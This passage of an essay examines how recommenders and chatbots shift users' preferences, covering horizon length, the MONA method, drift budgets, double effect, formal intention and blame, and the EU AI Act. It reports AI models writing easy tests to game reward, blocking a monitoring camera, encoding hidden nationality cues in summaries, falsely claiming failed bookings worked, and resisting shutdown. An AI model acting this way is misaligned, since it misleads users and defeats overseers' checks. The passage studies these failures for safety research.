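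The last column shows that the effect of a longer horizon depends on how the designer lengthens it. If training divides use into evenings of twenty posts, the best plan for an evening is nineteen news stories followed by one clickbait post, and the user opens the app the next day disillusioned. If the horizon instead moves along with the user, there is always another post to come, so the feed never shows clickbait.

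YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk on reinforcement learning at YouTube and report that the company tested the idea successfully.

### What later reward leaves out

As with the cliffhanger at 1 a.m., the longer horizon helps here only because the harm to the user lowers later reward. With a longer horizon, the score of an action is

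immediate reward + V(θ′),

where θ′ is the user's state after the action and V(θ′) is the reward that a user in that state will bring later. Whether the change is good for the user doesn't enter into V.

| Change in the user | Lowers later reward, so training discourages it | Raises later reward, so training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad for the user | Clickbait makes a reader distrust the feed | A viewer can no longer stop watching |
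| Good for the user | A pupil learns to work without the chatbot | A pupil becomes curious and asks more questions |

A change that leaves later reward the same, such as distrust of doctors, goes uncounted at every horizon.

Lengthening the horizon can therefore replace one harm with another. Suppose the feed can also show a serial whose first instalment earns only 6 but hooks the user, so that each later instalment earns 14.

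| Posts counted | Best total if clickbait comes first | If news comes first | If the serial comes first | What the feed shows first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | Clickbait |
| 2 | 17 | 22 | 20 | News |
| 3 | 22 | 32 | 34 | The serial |

Only a horizon of two avoids both harms, and a designer would have to know these payoffs to find it. If the first instalment earned 9 instead of 6, the serial would already have the higher total at two posts, 23 to 22, and no horizon would avoid both harms.

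Carroll and colleagues describe the same trade-off between clickbait and addiction but give no numbers. They conclude that changing the horizon is not guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether real recommenders trained over long horizons discover strategies like the serial.

A longer horizon doesn't always increase the total reward. *MONA* gives an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Looking one step further makes the wrong path seem better because the loss at its end is still beyond the agent's horizon.

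### The dispute over long-horizon alignment

Denton and colleagues call for "long-horizon alignment" of chatbots, training that accounts for how months or years of use change people. If this meant adding up ratings or visits over a longer period, it would have the same problem as the serial, because a user who depends on a chatbot for comfort may rate it highly and return every day for years.

Denton and colleagues recognize this problem in the history of recommenders. Platforms moved from clicks and likes to "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by retention or sustained engagement. According to their paper, these metrics often failed to reduce addiction, echo chambers and damage to relationships, and sometimes made them worse.

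They propose measuring well-being itself, through methods such as repeated diaries and studies that follow the same people over time. They want developers to turn the results into training objectives, metrics and constraints on training data. The objection to counting engagement does not apply to this version, because a measured loss of well-being would count against a chatbot even if the user came back more often.

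Whether developers make the measurements part of the reward still matters. Suppose a companion app earns reward when users say, six months later, that they are satisfied with their friendships. Its replies could raise that score by encouraging people to call their friends, or by leading them to expect less of friends. The reward favours good changes over bad ones only to the extent that good changes score higher on the questionnaire.

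Developers can avoid this by using the measurements to decide which replies to reward now. If a trial finds that uncritical agreement leaves people less satisfied with their friends, developers can give agreeable replies a lower score in training. The score then depends only on the reply, so the user's later preferences can't affect it. This protection weakens if developers run a new trial for every model and release whichever one gets the best answers from participants, because that creates an outer loop that optimizes for those answers.

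This approach is slow. Denton and colleagues note that long studies are hard to scale up, that outcomes are difficult to trace to a particular model behaviour, and that the evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model. They also don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for them. Developers who choose a longer horizon would still have to state whose welfare they are optimizing, by which values, and who receives the benefits and harms.

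### An overseer's forecast

Training can also count later effects by having someone predict them. *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", scores each action by

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person or another model. Training looks only at this one score, and the estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

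An overseer for the feed with the serial might subtract 5 for clickbait and 10 for the serial. The scores would then be 7 for clickbait, −4 for the serial and 10 for news, so the feed would show news even at a horizon of one. The overseer could also add points for a post that makes a pupil curious. A longer horizon can't distinguish the hooked viewer from the curious pupil, because both bring more reward.

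The researchers tested the method on a two-step programming task. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored each test for validity and correctness, but did not score how well the tests together covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

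The model could cheat by writing tests that are correct but too easy. For example, its code might pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and both sets might get full marks for correctness.

| Tests | Credit for writing them, ordinary training | Credit for writing them, *MONA* |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards, and checked its code against ten to twenty hidden tests per problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, such as tests that all had the same correct answer, and code that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward but did badly on the hidden tests. With *MONA*, the model also tried easy tests during training, but it earned less reward and did better on the hidden tests.

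The comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well, but the setting is artificial. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. They did not study preferences in any of their three experiments, so whether an overseer can forecast how a reply will change a person remains untested.

An overseer may not be able to forecast small preference shifts. An overseer can see that a serial is designed to hook people, but a conversation that shifts a user's preferences by 0.001 standard deviations looks like any other. If the overseer wrongly believes that warm replies are harmless, the error will affect training in every conversation. Poor forecasts may also tempt designers to lengthen the horizon again. In a grid game from the same paper, noisier forecasts meant that the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task, and longer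 horizons made it more likely to block the camera that monitored it.

The overseer's choice of what to forecast matters as much as the accuracy of the forecast. The paper proves that with perfect forecasts of later reward, training one step at a time finds the policy that is best over the whole period. For the serial at three posts, such a forecast would add 28 to the first instalment's 6, for a total of 34, which would again beat news. The feed would then hook the user just as a long-horizon system would. The path test would show no incentive to control the user's later tastes, because the score depends on the forecast and not on what the user comes to want. To protect users, the overseer has to forecast their interests rather than their clicks.

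The forecast must also stay independent of outcomes. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When they based the approval score on the decision a fixed copy of a model made from the summary, the trained model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. A company would create a similar problem if it kept retraining its forecasts on what users later do, as with recommenders that predict session watch time.

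*MONA* leaves the incentives within a single step in place. A reply can still earn a higher score by misleading the overseer, and the researchers say the method does not solve sycophancy. It can also make a system less capable, because the system no longer learns good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2025, the researchers did not recommend it for existing systems.

### A limit on total shift

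Designers can instead limit how far a system may change people, without predicting whether the changes will be good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as one of several constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve a user's estimated well-being. They compare the user's preferences θ_t at each step under the system's policy π with what they would have been under a baseline policy π₀:

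Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The sum of these gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap δ_max.

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot moves the user another 0.001 standard deviations from the baseline. After n conversations, the sum of the user's distances from the baseline is 0.001 × n(n + 1)/2, so a budget of 100 runs out at the 447th conversation, when the user has moved by about 0.45. A single shift of 0.1 that lasts for 1,000 conversations would use the same budget. Because the rule counts a shift at every step it lasts, it can detect a slow drift that no test of a single conversation would.

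Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. With a cap of 0.01, this chatbot would break the rule at the eleventh conversation, even though it changes the user very slowly. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the difference between one gap and the next.

The formula also averages preferences before measuring the distance, so it misses the effect of a feed that is equally likely to make a user much more or much less political. Carey's impact incentive, which measures the distance first, would count that effect.

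The main weakness of limiting distance from a baseline is that it treats good and bad changes alike. A limit strict enough to stop a chatbot from isolating someone may also stop a tutor from getting them to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues examined the strictest version, in which a user's preferences must develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the system could meet this requirement only by doing nothing. The penalized recommender in the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues is less strict because it trades distance from a baseline against engagement.

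A suitable baseline can make the limit more sensible, and for a tutoring program Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. They acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because the limit would then protect those preferences from change. They leave open which baseline, distance measure and budget size to use. Preferences are also hidden, so a company would have to infer both what its users want and what they would have wanted without the system.

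A budget doesn't remove the incentive to change users either. If the estimate of well-being relies on engagement or ratings and the system counts later reward, the best policy uses its budget for the shifts that raise those numbers most. If the budget were enough to hook a viewer on the serial or interest them in mathematics, but not both, the policy would choose the serial whenever that brings more reward.

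## Whether a foreseen side effect is less wrong than an intended one

The serial that hooks a viewer and the lessons that interest a pupil in mathematics can both raise later reward. Knowing that a shift is incentivized therefore doesn't tell us whether it is bad, and neither does knowing that it is incidental. All four combinations occur:

| | Good for the user | Bad for the user |
|---|---|---|
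| Someone or something gains by the shift | A tutor means to make a pupil like mathematics, and succeeds | A video app hooks a viewer on a serial to get later clicks |
| The shift is a side effect | A feed shows recipes because they get clicks, and a reader comes to enjoy cooking | A news feed ranks stories by today's clicks, and its readers' views harden |

The tutor sets out to change what the pupil likes, and parents pay for that. The news feed's training doesn't favour hardened views, but partisan stories get a few more clicks than balanced ones, and after a year readers are less willing to listen to the other side. If only aims mattered, the tutor's influence would be more wrong than the feed's.

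Those who think that aims matter usually claim only that a *harmful* change needs a stronger justification when it is a means than when it is a side effect. Applying this claim requires judging which changes are harmful, and the person changed may answer differently before and after the change.

### When the earlier and the later self disagree

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content. She now approves of the assistant's influence, though it would have horrified her at the start.

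They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by the standards of every cognitive state that the person could reach. In the conspiracy example, each version of Bob can rate a whole plan, including the steps at which he would think differently. Over three steps, the ratings are:

| Who judges | Never show the videos | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 30 | −300 |
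| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |

Adding the two ratings gives −270 for never showing the videos and 0 for always showing them, so the total favors always showing them, which most people wouldn't accept. Original Bob could exaggerate how much he dislikes the videos, but the converted Bob could then exaggerate too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end.

A rule that always defers to the earlier self protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, even though the two cases have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice may depend on facts missing from the mathematical description.

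They also propose a cautious standard, *unambiguous desirability*, under which every reachable self must rate a policy at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets this standard. When that is true of a product, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the product.

The two Bobs would disagree just as much if his conversion had been a side effect. But the incentive affects how much to trust the later Bob's approval. If training rewarded the system for producing a satisfied Bob, his satisfaction is weak evidence that the change was good for him, because the system would have produced it even if the change had been bad for him. Approval that training did not reward is somewhat better evidence, although it still comes from someone the system has changed.

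### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say when someone may cause a foreseen harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker while intending only to save their own life. In a modern example, many people condemn a bomber pilot who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, but not one who attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die.

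In a version from 1949, Joseph Mangan sets four conditions for an action with a good and a bad effect:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require people to minimize the harm and to consider less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that this can mean accepting more risk or giving up some of the benefit.

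Suppose a partisan story has a 6% chance of a click and a balanced one 5%. Showing news is harmless in itself, post-by-post training doesn't aim to harden readers' views, and the click comes before any change in the reader. The feed therefore seems to meet the first three conditions, the second and third because its training is myopic. But myopia doesn't help it meet the fourth, proportionality. One extra click per hundred stories is a poor reason for hardening the views of thousands of people, especially if a slightly different ranking would avoid it.

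The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse the feed merely because the harm is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the idea that harmful side effects are always permissible as a common misreading, and notes that a doctor who wants only to relieve pain still may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine.

Critics doubt that the line between means and side effects is clear enough to matter morally. If a company wants readers to be angry because angry readers click more, it is unclear whether it also intends the hardened views that come with the anger. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it, so someone who says that a feed "wants" to radicalize its readers may be expressing disapproval more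 than describing how the feed works.

Others, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that intentions matter for judging how well a person deliberated, but not for whether the action was permissible. On that view, it does little to excuse a ranking model that it didn't aim to shift readers' preferences. The model doesn't deliberate, so we can judge only what it does to readers and whether people should allow it.

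### What a myopic policy intends

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. This test doesn't depend on how an observer feels about the outcome. In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

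A system that counts reward over three steps shows Bob conspiracy videos at every step, for a total reward of 100. Suppose Bob were certain to become a conspiracy theorist after the first step, whatever the system did. The system could then leave him alone at the first step and show him conspiracy videos at the next two, for a total of 10 + 100 + 100 = 210. Since this is better than the original plan, the system intended to convert him.

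Suppose the news feed reader's views were certain to harden whichever story came first. The partisan story would still win by 6% to 5%, so the hardening is unintended.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Everitt and colleagues use the same path test for instrumental control incentives. Where the premises of the argument for myopia hold, a myopic policy therefore can't intend to change what users will want later. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also requires the agent to believe that it can affect the outcome. A click predictor estimates only the click, so it doesn't foresee the later change.

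The definition builds on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). Their paper, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, says that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts in order to affect the variable in question and the outcome is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the case of a recommender that earns most when a viewer falls asleep with the app still playing, though it can't make the viewer fall asleep. By the earlier definition, the recommender intends only that outcome and doesn't intend the viewer to watch while awake.

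Because a trained network's beliefs are hard to read, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. In a video game, an agent had learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running.

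The behavioural version of the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 recognised from the added sentence what the text was about. The same problem arises with a feed. It will show different stories to a reader whose views have hardened, whether or not it ever gained by hardening them, so only the stories it picks before the change are evidence of intention.

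### The developer who measures the drift

Now suppose the company follows its readers for a year and finds that the views of 30% have hardened, compared with 10% in a test group that saw a mixed ranking. The company keeps the old ranking. The people who run the policy now foresee that it will harden some readers' views, even though the policy itself still does not predict this.

What they intend depends on why they prefer the old ranking. Suppose it brings three more clicks per reader per week, but complaints about it cost as much as one click earns, leaving a net advantage of two. The extra clicks can come from the stories' immediate appeal or from readers whose views have hardened. The last column applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to the company's choice.

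| Extra clicks from immediate appeal | Extra clicks from hardened views | Does the company intend the hardening? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | No |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | Yes |

When there are several possible reasons, the definition counts a set of outcomes as intended if the alternative would be just as good with all of them guaranteed, but not with any left out. In the third row, guaranteeing either source of extra clicks would make the mixed ranking worth 1.5 clicks, still less than the old ranking's net advantage of two. The mixed ranking is as good as the old one only if both are guaranteed, so the company intends both. In the second row, guaranteeing the clicks from immediate appeal is enough, because it makes the mixed ranking worth 2.5. The company gains from the hardening there but, by this definition, doesn't intend it. Intention is therefore narrower than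 incentive, and the readers are equally affected in all four rows.

Lawyers also use a wider notion, *indirect intent*, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane for an insurance payout indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. A company that has measured the drift comes close to indirectly intending it, although the drift is nearly certain only for the readership as a whole, not for any one reader.

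Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blame separate from intention. They compare an action a with an alternative a′ and start from the difference in the probability of the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any cost. The larger N is, the less the cost reduces the blame. The degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives.

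Switching to the mixed ranking lowers by 0.2 the probability that a reader's views harden, and costs the company 2. Suppose closing the feed would lower that probability by 0.25 and cost the company 9.

| N | Blame relative to the mixed ranking | Blame relative to closing the feed | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |

The result is the same whether or not the company intended the hardening. But whoever applies the formula has to choose N and decide which costs count. Danger to life excuses a bystander from attempting a rescue, and whether lost clicks excuse a company in the same way is a moral question.

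The company may still be to blame even if it didn't measure the drift. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to judge blame by the probabilities the agent *should* have had. Their example is a doctor who doesn't read the warnings about a drug and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. A company that tests its feed only for single sessions is in a similar position if a year-long test would easily have revealed the drift. If no feasible test could have detected it, the company has a much better excuse.

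Competition complicates the calculation because if readers who left would see equally partisan stories on other feeds, one company's choice hardly affects whether their views harden, and δ is close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem for fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, each expecting the others to overfish. As a group, they are almost fully to blame, because together they could have saved the fishery. The definitions leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

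### Removing the motive or judging the influence

Krueger, Farquhar and their colleagues have good reason to start with the system's incentive to shift preferences, since removing it doesn't require anyone to rank people's beliefs. Normative ambiguity strengthens this argument, because when two versions of a person disagree, it helps if the system gains nothing from either one prevailing.

A system with an incentive to produce an effect is also harder to correct. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and intends every necessary step, including resisting attempts to switch it off. Similarly, if a company removes one kind of story that hardens views, a feed rewarded for hardening views still has an incentive to find another kind. A feed without that incentive may still pick another harmful story, but only if the story happens to get the most clicks. Lacking the incentive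 is therefore an advantage, provided that beliefs are stable enough to withstand influence that isn't aimed at them.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that this condition holds in many real settings. They also observe that any choice of content will influence the user. A company therefore can't avoid influencing people by declining to take a view on it.

Before launch, when nobody knows how a feed will change its readers, removing its incentive to change them is often the best protection available. After a year of measurements, the company is choosing between known effects. The lack of an incentive still makes the feed easier to correct, but it doesn't justify leaving the feed uncorrected. The doctrine of double effect also supports correcting it, because the doctrine requires people to look for a less harmful way to achieve their aim.

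### "The objective, or the effect" in EU law

The EU AI Act's ban on certain kinds of manipulation can apply even without intent. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers AI systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added the reference to effect to the original proposal so that the ban would also cover unintended distortion.

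The ban seems to cover incidental shifts, but *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that it applies only if several conditions all hold. Three of these conditions exclude much of what a myopic feed does.

- **The technique.** It must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence, alter or control behaviour. Merely incidental manipulation may fall outside this description.
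- **The distortion.** The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. A reader whose views harden over several years may never make a single decision that anyone can trace to the feed.
- **The harm.** It must be significant, and the system must cause it or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. Narrower tastes would rarely qualify.

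Purpose therefore matters again for the first condition, even though the distortion can be unintended. The news feed probably does not meet that condition, and so escapes the ban, because ranking stories by their chance of a click is neither hidden from the senses nor aimed at controlling anyone. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback are a harder case. Some learned to claim that a failed booking had worked, which is deceptive even though no developer wanted it, but a missed booking is seldom a significant harm. A companion app that learned to talk users out of medical treatment would come much closer to meeting every condition.

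How closely depends partly on whether "objectively aiming" includes an aim that arose in training without anyone choosing it. The guidelines can't settle this. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.
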